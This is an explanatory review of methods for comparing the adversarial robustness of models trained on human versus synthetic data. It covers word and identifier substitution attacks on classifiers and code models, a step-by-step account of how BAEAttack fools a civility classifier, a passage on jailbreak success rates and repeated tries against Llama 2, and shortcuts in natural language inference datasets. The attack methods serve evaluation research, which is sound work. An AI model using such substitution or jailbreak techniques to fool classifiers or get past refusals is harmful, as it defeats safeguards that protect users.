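*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a newer attack that did even worse. Although it did well on automatic measures, human evaluators found that only 7% of its altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The researchers mainly suspect the way the attack picks replacement words. It uses a masked language model, which proposes words that fit a gap in a sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. Nearly all the texts in this check came from attacks on a classifier that had already undergone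 adversarial training, so the attack may have needed unusually drastic edits.

BAEAttack also takes its replacement words from a masked language model, and it produced the 81% and 38% success rates in the RoBERTa comparison. Awal and colleagues relied on the attack programs' built-in constraints and on automatic similarity scores to preserve meaning. If readers had rejected half of the altered ChatGPT comments and a tenth of the altered human ones for changing the meaning, the success rates would fall to about 41% and 34%, closing most of the gap. These rejection rates are invented, and multiplying by them may correct too much, since a program stops at the first swap that works and might have found a valid one if it had continued. Still, the size of the real gap is uncertain until someone reads the altered comments.

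Several papers describe how to check this. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the change preserves the meaning, and accepting an attack only if the average is at least 4. For reading comprehension, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) has two people try to answer the question from the altered passage, and a third looks at the cases where they disagree.

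In *EST-PRM* (2026), a study of models that score the steps of mathematical solutions, three experts checked 500 altered solutions without knowing which attack had produced them or how the models had scored them. The researchers then removed the solutions flagged as invalid, which left 4,687 of the original 5,000. In a comparison of human and synthetic training data, the checkers should also not know which model each altered text was meant to fool, because an attack may need cruder edits to fool one model than the other.

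### The crossed test

Even valid attacks give a misleading comparison if the two models face different test items. Here are invented attack success rates for a model trained on human data and one trained on synthetic data:

| | Human test items | Synthetic test items |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on human data | 40% | 60% |
| Model trained on synthetic data | 35% | 58% |

If a researcher splits each dataset into a training part and a test part, each model faces only items from its own source. The comparison is then 40% against 58%, and human data seems better by 18 points. Yet the model trained on synthetic data has the lower rate in both columns. The apparent gap combines a small advantage from the training data with a large disadvantage from the test items:

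$$58-40=\underbrace{(35-40)}_{\text{training data}}+\underbrace{(58-35)}_{\text{test items}}=-5+23.$$

A crossed test would fix this by attacking each trained model on both kinds of items. It requires no extra training, only more runs of the attack. If Awal and colleagues split each of their two sets of comments into training and test data separately, their 38% and 81% each come from a model tested only on the kind of comments it was trained on. Running the two missing combinations would show how much of the 43-point gap comes from the training data.

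The two columns may rank the models differently. If each model does better on the kind of text it was trained on, neither is more robust in general, and the column for human-written items should count for more if people will use the model.

Crossing can matter even when the inputs are the same. In code summarisation, both models describe code written by people, but the score depends on how closely each description matches a reference. Awal and colleagues generated new reference descriptions for the test code as well as the training code. If each model is scored against references from its own source, the comparison has the same problem as in the table, except that the references differ instead of the inputs.

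### Other conditions of a fair comparison

The two training sets should match in size, text length and label proportions. Test items should also be similar in length, because a longer text gives an attack more words to change. Comparing sets of equal budget is also sensible, since synthetic examples are cheap and a developer may care more about what the same money buys. It is best to report both comparisons. The question-answering researchers generated about 87,000 synthetic questions to match the size of a human-written set, and also trained on much larger synthetic sets.

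The attack must have the same number of tries against both models and the same limits on what it may change. The number of tries can greatly affect the success rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. If a single try works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 independent tries will work 98% of the time. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests without a jailbreak, generating 50 answers to each at a highly random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful.

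An attack must also distinguish more robust models from less robust ones. Kaur points out that a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind a given model is. A tie between models under a very strong or very weak attack is therefore uninformative.

A test of refusal must use requests that a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model should not be marked down for answering.

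Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines things such as the order of the examples, so changing the seed gives a slightly different model. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports results from six training runs of each model. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.8 points on questions written to fool a model, and it reached 4.4 on one dataset from another source. Performance on a collection of small skill tests also varied a lot. A two-point gap between two models trained once each therefore means little. Liu and colleagues tried five seeds, found only minor variation and reported results for one, which is reasonable for their models but would need checking for others.

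Test items can also leak into the training data through the generator, which may have seen the test set during its own training and reproduce parts of it. The question-answering researchers removed the 0.3% of their additional source passages that shared a run of eight words with a test set. This filter catches copies but misses rewordings, which a generator is likely to produce. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of a closed generator such as ChatGPT, so the safest test uses items that people wrote after the generator was trained.

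Finally, the model that writes the synthetic training data should not also write the attacks. Its attacks will tend to resemble its other text, which gives a model trained on that text an unfair advantage over one trained on human data. Awal and colleagues avoid this problem in the RoBERTa comparison, where ChatGPT wrote the comments and separate programs attacked them. The model that writes the training data should not act as judge either, given the evidence that judge models rate their own writing more highly.

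## Word and identifier substitutions in software text and code

The RoBERTa result of 38% against 81% is one of 39 comparisons in the same study. Awal and colleagues ran nine substitution attacks on six pre-trained models across three tasks. A substitution attack replaces words in a text, or names in a program, until the model changes its answer. In 31 of the 39 comparisons, the attack succeeded less often against the copy trained on human data than against the copy trained on model-generated data. The count of 31 overstates the advantage of human data, though, because in two of the three tasks the two copies were also tested on different items.

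Awal and colleagues presented the full study at EASE, a software engineering conference, in June 2025. An earlier version, *Comparing Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Code Generation* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2024), covers only one task and two models.

### The three tasks and their data

The tests on review comments covered five attacks on each of three small general-purpose language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT), for 15 combinations. The tests on clone detection and code summarisation used models pre-trained on program code, including PLBART, with 12 combinations for each task.

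Clone detection means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The human examples come from SemanticCloneBench, a collection of paired answers to the same question on Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site, including 1,000 pairs in Java. The synthetic examples come from GPTCloneBench. To build it, Alam and colleagues gave GPT-3 one human fragment at a time and asked for ten distinct implementations.

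GPTCloneBench pairs each GPT-3 fragment with a human one. Awal and colleagues wanted purely synthetic pairs, so they dropped the human fragment and paired two GPT-3 fragments derived from it. Ten fragments allow $\binom{10}{2}=45$ pairs, and they picked one at random. GPT-3 had not produced usable clones for every original, so they ended up with 948 synthetic pairs, compared with 1,000 human pairs.

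Each original pair in both sets was then expanded into six: one pair of fragments that do the same thing with different code, two exact copies (a fragment matched with itself), and three pairs of unrelated fragments. The final sets contain 6,000 human and 5,688 synthetic examples, half of them non-clones. The sets are well matched because they have similar sizes and label proportions and come from the same programming questions.

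However, the synthetic pairs come from GPT-3, which was not very reliable at writing code that does the same thing in a different way. *Unveiling the potential of large language models* (2023) puts its accuracy at 62.14%. GPTCloneBench was therefore filtered with a program called NiCad to remove pairs whose code was too alike, and nine people checked that the remaining pairs did the same thing, according to *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025). But these checks compared GPT-3's code with the human original, so two GPT-3 fragments could still be near-copies of each other. If both use the name `total` for a running sum, a model can learn to spot clones by their shared names, and an attack that renames `total` in one fragment defeats that shortcut. This might explain part of the gap in clone detection, but nobody seems to have measured how alike the GPT-3 pairs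 are.

In code summarisation, only the descriptions differ between the two training sets.

### A substitution attack on one comment

Consider an invented review comment: "Thanks, this looks good, but please rename the helper before merging." Suppose the classifier gives "civil" a probability of 0.97. TextAttack, a library of attack programs that Awal and colleagues cite, includes a version of BAEAttack that works like this:

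1. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of "civil" falls. Suppose it falls by 0.20 without "good", by 0.15 without "Thanks" and by 0.01 without "helper". The program will then start with "good".
2. It blanks out "good" and has BERT propose up to 50 words that fit the gap, such as "fine", "great", "bad" and "stupid".
3. It discards any proposal that is a different part of speech from the original word, although a noun may replace a verb and the reverse.
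4. It tries the remaining words on the classifier. If several of them change the answer, it picks the one that leaves the comment closest in meaning to the original, according to an automatic measure. If none does, it keeps the word that lowers the probability most and moves on to "Thanks".
5. It stops when the answer changes or when no words are left to try. It never changes the same word twice, and it skips very common words such as "this" and "but".

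If substituting "fine" changes the answer to "uncivil", the attack has exposed a real weakness. The attack also counts as a success if only "stupid" changes the answer, even though most people would call the new comment uncivil.

To prevent this, BAEAttack compares the meaning of the text around the changed word before and after the swap and rejects large changes. TextAttack's version skips this check for texts shorter than 15 words, such as the 11-word example. According to a note in the code, the original BAEAttack set the minimum similarity for short texts so low that the check would almost always accept the new text.

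TextFooler, another of the five attacks on comments, searches in much the same way but is stricter about single words. It takes replacements from a table of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move opposites further apart. Each replacement must reach a minimum similarity to the original word, even in a short text. TextAttack's version also has a long list of words it may not change, including "please". A civility classifier might rely on that word, and this version could not exploit that.

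Of the other three, BERT-Attack also uses BERT to generate replacements, PWWS takes synonyms from a lexical database, and TextBugger mostly misspells words. A misspelling seldom changes a comment's meaning, so TextBugger's successes are more likely to be valid.

For code, the attacks rename identifiers, which are the names of variables and functions. Renaming `total` to `flag` throughout a fragment doesn't change what the fragment does. ALERT searches for names that suit the surrounding code and considers 30 candidates for each identifier. MHM proposes random renamings for up to 100 rounds and accepts or rejects each one by a probability rule. WIR-Random ranks identifiers by their influence on the prediction and replaces them one by one with randomly chosen names. BEAMAttack (not the attack of the same name on misinformation classifiers) also changes only names.

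Renaming can still change the correct label for exact copies, which make up a third of the examples in the clone sets. The 2024 version lists them separately from clones written in different code. If the classifier had to tell the two apart, renaming a variable in one fragment would move the pair out of the exact-copy category. This affects the human and synthetic sets equally, so it should inflate both success rates without favouring either.

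### Scores before and after the attacks

On unaltered comments, the copies trained on ChatGPT's comments scored 0.96, and those trained on human comments scored 0.94 to 0.95. Training on synthetic data also gave higher scores in code summarisation, measured by BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a description shares with a reference. In clone detection, human data gave higher scores on every measure, and with PLBART the scores were 0.81 for human data and 0.69 for synthetic data.

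The higher BLEU scores may reflect only more predictable wording, because reference code descriptions are easier to match when a generator writes them all in the same style.

On comments, models trained on human data had the lower attack success rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of attack and model. Synthetic data did better in the other five, which were TextBugger with all three models and PWWS with BERT and RoBERTa. The TextBugger result is a little surprising, because people misspell words and ChatGPT hardly ever does, so training on human comments might be expected to help against misspellings. For RoBERTa, at least, the TextBugger difference was small enough to be due to chance.

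On the two code tasks, attacks succeeded less often against the copies trained on human data in 21 of 24 combinations. Awal and colleagues also say that attacks needed more queries against the copies trained on human data in 26 of the 39 combinations, although the count from their published figures is 27, with one tie.

All 39 combinations rest on three pairs of datasets, so they are far from independent, and counting them makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If ChatGPT's comments are easy to attack for some reason unrelated to training, that can affect the results for all 15 combinations on comments.

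### The largest gap

RoBERTa under BAEAttack, the combination with the largest gap (37.91% against 80.87%), is also the only one of the 15 in which ChatGPT's altered comments stayed closer in meaning to their originals than the human ones did. Awal and colleagues measured this with Sentence-BERT, a model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning. The average similarity for this combination is 0.88 for ChatGPT's comments and 0.75 for human ones. In the other 14 combinations, the average for ChatGPT's comments is never above 0.80.

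RoBERTa may have been so fragile on these comments that attacks could succeed with tiny changes of meaning. But the successful attacks changed an average of 15 characters per comment, about the same as with BERT and DistilBERT, and the other similarity measures do not stand out either. This run may also have used different settings, or the table may have a misprint (one of its other figures lacks a decimal point). Someone should repeat the run before anyone treats 43 points as a typical effect of synthetic data.

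Short comments may also have inflated BAEAttack's success rates. For ChatGPT's comments, the average of 15 changed characters corresponds to a character-level similarity of 0.81. If that score is one minus the share of characters changed, these comments were around 80 characters long, or about 14 words. The same calculation gives about 70 characters for the human comments. These estimates are rough because they come from dividing averages and cover only successful attacks, but they suggest that many comments of both kinds fell below the 15-word limit. If the researchers used TextAttack's version, the program would then often have made swaps without checking the meaning of the whole comment. This would apply to both kinds of comments, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but an unknown share of the successes may be cases like "this looks stupid".

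### Each copy faced its own kind of test item

Awal and colleagues illustrate their comparison with an attack on CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code. For one Stack Overflow question, they used MHM to attack two copies of the model. The copy trained on human code still recognised the pair of human answers as clones. The copy trained on GPT-3's code failed to recognise the corresponding pair of GPT-3 answers after the attack changed a single name. The two cases differ in both the training data and the test pair.

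Throughout the clone-detection experiment, the researchers attacked each copy only on pairs from its own collection. They seem to have done the same with the comments. They explain the lower robustness of the copies trained on ChatGPT's comments by what the attacks did to ChatGPT's texts, which makes sense only if those were the texts attacked. They do not report a crossed test for either task.

Code summarisation comes closest to a fair test, since both copies face human-written code. The copy trained on human data had the lower attack success rate in at least nine of the 12 combinations. However, the comparison may still be uneven because of how success is measured. A description is rarely just right or wrong, so an attack succeeds when the model's description drifts far enough from the reference. If the synthetic copy starts with a higher BLEU score against more uniform references, its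 score has further to fall, and the same change in its output might count differently.

### Clone detectors that failed without an attack

In the 2024 version, CodeBERT was a poor clone detector even before any attack. It was right on 32% of the human test pairs after training on human code and on 36% of the synthetic pairs after training on synthetic code. Half of all pairs were non-clones, so always answering "not a clone" would have been right about 50% of the time. CodeGPT, another model pre-trained on code, did better, at 61% and 62%.

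Awal and colleagues argue that this doesn't threaten the comparison because the two copies of each model performed about equally. Equal accuracy helps, but for a detector this weak, many of the correct answers that the attacks targeted may be lucky guesses that almost any change would overturn. If so, we can't infer much from the rates about how a working clone detector would behave.

These are the success rates for both models, with the average number of characters that successful attacks changed:

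| Model and attack | Success rate, human data | Success rate, synthetic data | Characters changed, human data | Characters changed, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, MHM | 48.7% | 54.5% | 109.6 | 52.4 |
| CodeBERT, WIR-Random | 46.9% | 63.6% | 106.6 | 54.1 |
| CodeBERT, ALERT | 21.7% | 54.5% | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| CodeGPT, MHM | 29.3% | 33.7% | 206.7 | 147.6 |
| CodeGPT, WIR-Random | 25.2% | 27.5% | 178.1 | 158.7 |
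| CodeGPT, ALERT | 11.1% | 20.9% | 61.3 | 43.6 |

Human data has the lower success rate in every row. Each test set had only about 850 to 900 pairs, and the attacks targeted roughly 300 of these per copy for CodeBERT and somewhat over 500 for CodeGPT. With samples this small, the gaps for MHM on both models and for WIR-Random on CodeGPT are smaller than two standard errors. The other three gaps are too large to be explained by chance.

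Under MHM, the two copies of CodeBERT would have about the same robust accuracy. The copy trained on human code would still be right on about $0.32\times(1-0.487)=16\%$ of its pairs, and the copy trained on synthetic code on about $0.36\times(1-0.545)=16\%$. The attack succeeds about six points less often against the copy trained on human code, but the synthetic copy starts with more correct answers, which offsets the difference. Under ALERT, the copy trained on human code has clearly higher robust accuracy, at about 25% against 16%.

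The researchers also tried an attack called StyleTransfer, which rewrites whole statements without changing what the program does. For example, it may swap a `for` loop for a `while` loop or insert code that never runs. None of the 500 candidate rewrites they generated fooled either model, whichever data it was trained on. Awal and colleagues take this as a sign that training had made the models robust to such rewrites. That is hard to reconcile with CodeBERT's accuracy of 32%. Perhaps the models relied mostly on the names in the code rather than its structure, which would also explain why renaming worked so well.

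### What larger edits mean

In all 15 combinations on comments, successful attacks changed more characters when the copy was trained on ChatGPT's comments than when it was trained on human ones. For BERT under BERT-Attack, they changed an average of 15 characters with synthetic data and nine with human data. The difference was smallest under TextBugger, at four characters versus three.

Awal and colleagues count the larger edits against synthetic data because they want adversarial examples that stay close to the original. But if robustness is the distance to the nearest error, larger edits might mean that the copies trained on synthetic data were harder to fool.

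This second reading is an interpretation that differs from the one in the 2025 version but is close to the one in the 2024 version. In the 2024 version, attacks on clone detectors usually changed more characters when the model had learned from human code, as the table shows. Awal and colleagues counted this in favour of human data because the attacker had produced poorer adversarial examples. In the 2025 version, they counted smaller edits in favour of human data instead. If we applied the 2024 rule to the comments, synthetic data would win all 15 combinations on this measure.

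Neither rule is reliable here, because the averages leave out every comment that withstood the attack and the two copies were tested on different comments. A better comparison would limit the number of edits and count how many answers the attack fails to change. With a limit of nine characters, for example, the copy trained on ChatGPT's comments might do better even if it does worse with no limit. The published averages aren't enough to determine this.

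The edits were also large enough to raise doubts about meaning. For BERT under BERT-Attack, the altered and original comments had a Jaccard similarity of 0.59 with human data and 0.46 with synthetic data. If an attack replaces a share $r$ of the distinct words in a comment with new ones, the similarity is

$$J=\frac{1-r}{1+r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{1-J}{1+J}.$$

The attack therefore replaced about 26% of the words in human comments and 37% in ChatGPT's. Replacing more than a third of the words in a short comment may well change its meaning. If the more heavily edited comments were more often invalid, the success rates are more inflated for the synthetic copies than for the human comments.

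### Entropy, complexity and the number of names

Awal and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each kind of data. For comments, they measured the change in word-level entropy, which is

$$H=-\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of the words in a text that are the word $w$. Entropy is high when a text uses many different words about equally often. It rose after every attack and rose more for ChatGPT's comments. The researchers conclude that the attacks brought more randomness into those comments and that the models were less robust as a result.

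This probably reverses cause and effect. Entropy, calculated comment by comment, rises when an attack breaks up repetition. A comment of eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits, and replacing one of them with another new word leaves it at 3. An eight-word comment in which one word appears twice has an entropy of 2.75 bits, and replacing one of the repeats with a new word raises it to 3. An attack that replaces more words has more chances to break up repetition, and the attacks did replace more words in ChatGPT's comments. The larger rise in entropy may just reflect these larger edits, and it doesn't explain why a model changed its answer.

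Entropy can't explain the clone-detection results at all, because it didn't change there. Renaming `total` to `flag` throughout a fragment leaves the same pattern of repetition. The researchers instead compared the cyclomatic complexity of human and synthetic code, which is the number of independent paths through a program. The difference was statistically significant, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.17. This is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower:

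$$\delta=P(X>Y)-P(X<Y).$$

Without ties, a delta of 0.17 means the code from one source is more complex in about 58 or 59 of every 100 random pairings. Awal and colleagues call the effect small, and with thousands of fragments, even a small difference will be statistically significant. They suggest that the difference may help in training robust models, but they don't explain why more or fewer paths through a program should protect a model from changes in variable names.

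They also counted identifiers and found an average of 5.05 in human code and 5.26 in synthetic code, with a delta of 0.1. Having more identifiers to rename could make a renaming attack slightly easier. But a 4% increase seems far too small to explain why ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT rose from 21.7% to 54.5%, if the fragments in the 2024 version had similar numbers of identifiers.

The number of identifiers and the rise in entropy are also properties of the attacked texts, not of the training data. If either explanation is correct, ChatGPT's comments and GPT-3's code are easier to attack as test items, and a model trained on human-written data might fail on them just as often.

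### Results from other data and newer models

No one seems to have repeated this study with a newer generator. GPT-3 produced the synthetic code, and newer models may vary their wording and names either more or less than it does. The most similar recent comparison, by Schaffelder and Gatt, concerns harmful requests rather than substitutions, and in it the models trained on human answers often did worse.

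Related work on clone detection supports the worry about test items. Pinku (2024), in *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection*, tested several clone detectors on more than one collection. The single-language detectors all scored highly on BigCloneBench, but their scores on SemanticCloneBench varied widely, sometimes by over 20%, although people wrote the code in both collections. Changing the test collection can therefore shift scores a great deal without any synthetic data, and the comparison between SemanticCloneBench and GPTCloneBench changes both the collection and the author of the code.

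Newer models also seem to depend on names, though much less than the clone detectors did. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) compares how changes to characters, words and whole statements affect six models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct. Word changes include renaming variables, and statement changes include inserting code that does nothing. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, five of the six models were most robust to statement changes and least robust to word changes. This resembles the 2024 result in which renaming often worked and StyleTransfer never did. But the typical losses were small. One model's median relative degradation was 1.83% for word changes and 0.92% for character changes.

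Despite these small losses, newer models may still be vulnerable to ALERT and MHM, which search for the most damaging names. The results also come from models that write programs, so they may not apply to clone detectors, which only choose a label. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning code models on altered examples makes them more robust, usually with a slight loss of ordinary performance, so how a developer trains on a dataset could matter as much as whether a person or a model wrote it.

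## Shortcuts in natural language inference data

Researchers have identified several shortcuts in human-written natural language inference data and can check whether synthetic data contains the same ones. This makes the task more useful for studying what a model learned from its training data than attacks on words and names, which mainly show how easily a model changes its answer.

In natural language inference, a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is "neutral", because the dogs may be running for another reason.

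This example comes from the instructions for the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

### The hypothesis-only test

The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should say very little about it. The hypothesis-only test checks this by training a classifier on hypotheses and their labels, without any premises. If the three labels are equally common, the classifier should be right about a third of the time. A much higher score means that the hypotheses contain shortcuts. (Knowledge of the world could also help a little, because some sentences are unlikely to be true whatever the premise is.)

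Two 2018 papers found that classifiers could often label human-written inference data correctly from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier that was right on 67% of SNLI's test examples and about 53% of MultiNLI's, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two of the ten for which people had been asked to write hypotheses.

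Researchers call these shortcuts annotation artefacts, because they come from the way people produced the data. Crowd workers seem to have saved time by reusing a few strategies. To write an entailed hypothesis, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a detail or a purpose. For a contradiction, they negated something or switched to an incompatible activity, often sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example about the dogs encouraged some of these strategies, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick").

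To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word $w$ goes with each label $l$:

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

A word for which this share is high is a strong predictor of the label. Two-word phrases can be even more reliable. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is a contradiction.

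A high hypothesis-only score shows that shortcuts are available, but a model that sees both sentences might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test items into those their classifier got right without the premise and those it got wrong. Three inference models that saw both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the first group in SNLI and 69% to 73% on the second. The gap suggests that the models relied partly on the shortcuts, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons. They can't have relied on the shortcuts entirely, or they would have done much worse on the second group.

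Low scores from models that see only the hypotheses can also mislead. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms) of 21% to 29% for two such models. It compares these with 33% for guessing and concludes that the data are robust against simple artefacts. But if the models were only prompted, not trained on these hypotheses, they had no chance to learn the give-aways. A model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would also get an average F1 of only about 17%, however many give-aways there were.

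### Hypotheses written by language models

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) tests whether language models leave similar traces. The researchers gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct the crowd workers' instructions and a third of SNLI's training premises. Each model wrote hypotheses for all three labels, producing 133,629 training pairs, which the researchers compared with the human hypotheses for the same third of SNLI.

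They also checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source by hand. They agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 93% of the human ones, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth generator, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. GPT-4's labels were therefore about as reliable as the crowd workers', so wrong labels alone do not explain any shortcuts in its data.

They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses from each source and tested it on all four sources. This is a crossed test, with the following accuracies:

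| Training hypotheses | Tested on human | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

All four datasets fail the hypothesis-only test, the synthetic ones by a wider margin. When the training and test hypotheses came from the same source, the classifier correctly labeled 72% of human hypotheses and 86% to 96% of synthetic ones.

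The generators used much the same strategies as the crowd workers. Their entailed hypotheses contain general words such as "person" and "outdoors", their neutral ones add feelings or intentions ("enjoying", "trying"), and their contradictions bring in a different activity. But their hypotheses were far more repetitive. The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, 92% of the time with the label "contradiction", so about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. In the human set, the most common word that signals contradiction is "sleeping", which occurs 1,747 times and appears in only about 3% of the contradictions.

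A give-away does more damage if it is both reliable and common. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, use a statistic that combines the two:

$$z=\frac{\hat p(l\mid x)-\tfrac13}{\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\,/\,n}}$$

Here $x$ is a feature such as a word, $n$ is the number of examples that contain it, and $\hat p(l\mid x)$ is the share of those examples with label $l$. The score is the number of standard errors by which that share exceeds one third. For contradiction, "sleeping" scores about 45 in the human set and "swimming" scores about 159 in the GPT-4 set.

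A few words are enough to predict many of the labels in the synthetic sets. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a longer version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) limited a simple classifier to the ten most informative words in each training set. It scored over 60% on every synthetic set, but on the human set it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Some of the words that give away the label came from the instructions. "There" signals entailment in GPT-4's hypotheses, "catch" signals neutral in Llama's, and "sitting" and "couch" signal contradiction in Mistral's. All four words appear in the example about the dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspected the same effect in crowd workers, and language models are known to copy words from their prompts.

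The set-up may also have made the generators look more repetitive than they need to be. Crowd workers had guidelines against reusing the same sentence, but the generators handled each premise separately, with no record of their earlier outputs. The researchers tried only one prompt, and a different one might have produced far fewer mentions of swimming pools.

### Shortcuts that generators share

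Classifiers trained on one generator's hypotheses were 68% to 81% accurate on the other generators' hypotheses but only 51% to 65% accurate on human ones. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the generators may have similar biases. The gap is weaker evidence of biases that people lack than it appears, because human hypotheses are harder to classify in general. Even the classifier trained on human hypotheses was only 72% accurate on them.

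A better check is to keep the test hypotheses fixed and change the training source. On Llama's and Mistral's hypotheses, training on another generator's data beat training on human data by three to seven points. On GPT-4's hypotheses, training on human data beat training on Llama's data by seven points and Mistral's by 16. So the generators share shortcuts, but many are also common in human writing.

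Surprisingly, the human-trained classifier scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on human ones (72%). GPT-4 may have followed the crowd workers' strategies more consistently than the workers did. It may also have been trained on SNLI, but it doesn't seem to have copied it. Its hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label (an average Jaccard similarity of 0.20), and the researchers read thousands of generated hypotheses without finding that they were mere paraphrases.

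When two language models produce the same shortcuts, data written by one is a poor test of a model trained on data written by the other. Suppose a developer trains a model on Llama's pairs and it learns to ignore the premise. According to the table, it could score a respectable-looking 81% on a test set written by GPT-4 but only 58% on hypotheses written by people.

Proebsting and Poliak say it is unclear how much these shortcuts harm an inference model that sees both sentences. They cite earlier work showing that such models still use the premise even when they could do well without it. Measuring the harm would require training full inference models on human and synthetic pairs and testing them where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Zhang and Pavlick did this for a different shortcut.

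### Lexical overlap and the HANS challenge set

The hypothesis-only test cannot detect a shortcut that depends on both sentences. One such shortcut, called lexical overlap, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

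McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS to test for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause from it. They filled in 30 sentence templates to make 30,000 pairs. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs, so a model that relies on overlap should score close to 100% on that half and close to zero on the other.

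Four models trained on MultiNLI did almost exactly that, usually scoring below 10% on the second half. One of them, BERT, was right on about 84% of MultiNLI's own test items. People found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, averaging 75% on the first and 77% on the second. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

McCoy and colleagues found that 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut, based on negation, and keep relying on overlap elsewhere. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models then did very well on HANS, so training on the right examples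 can overcome the problem.

### The experiment with Llama 2

Zhang and Pavlick used Llama 2 7B both to generate data and as the model they trained. They fine-tuned one copy on MultiNLI to write new pairs for a given label. Other copies learned to classify pairs, starting with 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 human examples from MultiNLI to represent models at different stages of training.

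Each model then received a second round of fine-tuning on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs, with the labels equally common. There were three versions of each size:

- The original set contained human pairs from MultiNLI.
- The synthetic set was a random sample of the generator's output.
- The biased set was also synthetic, but every entailed hypothesis had full lexical overlap with its premise and no other hypothesis did.

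This gives 54 combinations. The researchers tested each resulting model on MultiNLI, all of HANS, and the part of HANS where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer.

On MultiNLI, the second round helped the less trained models, but neither human nor synthetic pairs improved the well-trained ones much. The comparison at the last starting point is a little uneven, because the model had already seen nearly all of MultiNLI. The original pairs were therefore almost all repeats, while the synthetic pairs were mostly new.

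Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic data to raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS. This pattern appeared clearly only for the model that started with 20,000 human examples. The model that started with all 391,722 also lost a fair amount on HANS, but its score did not fall steadily as the synthetic set grew. In most settings, though, adding human pairs raised the HANS score more, or lowered it less, than adding synthetic pairs.

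Results for the model with no earlier training need careful interpretation. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "not entailed". *Generalization in NLI* (2021) points out that this biases a model that answers at random towards "not entailed". If the model chose its three labels equally often, it would be right on about two-thirds of the examples where overlap gives the wrong answer, so a drop from that level could just mean that it had stopped guessing.

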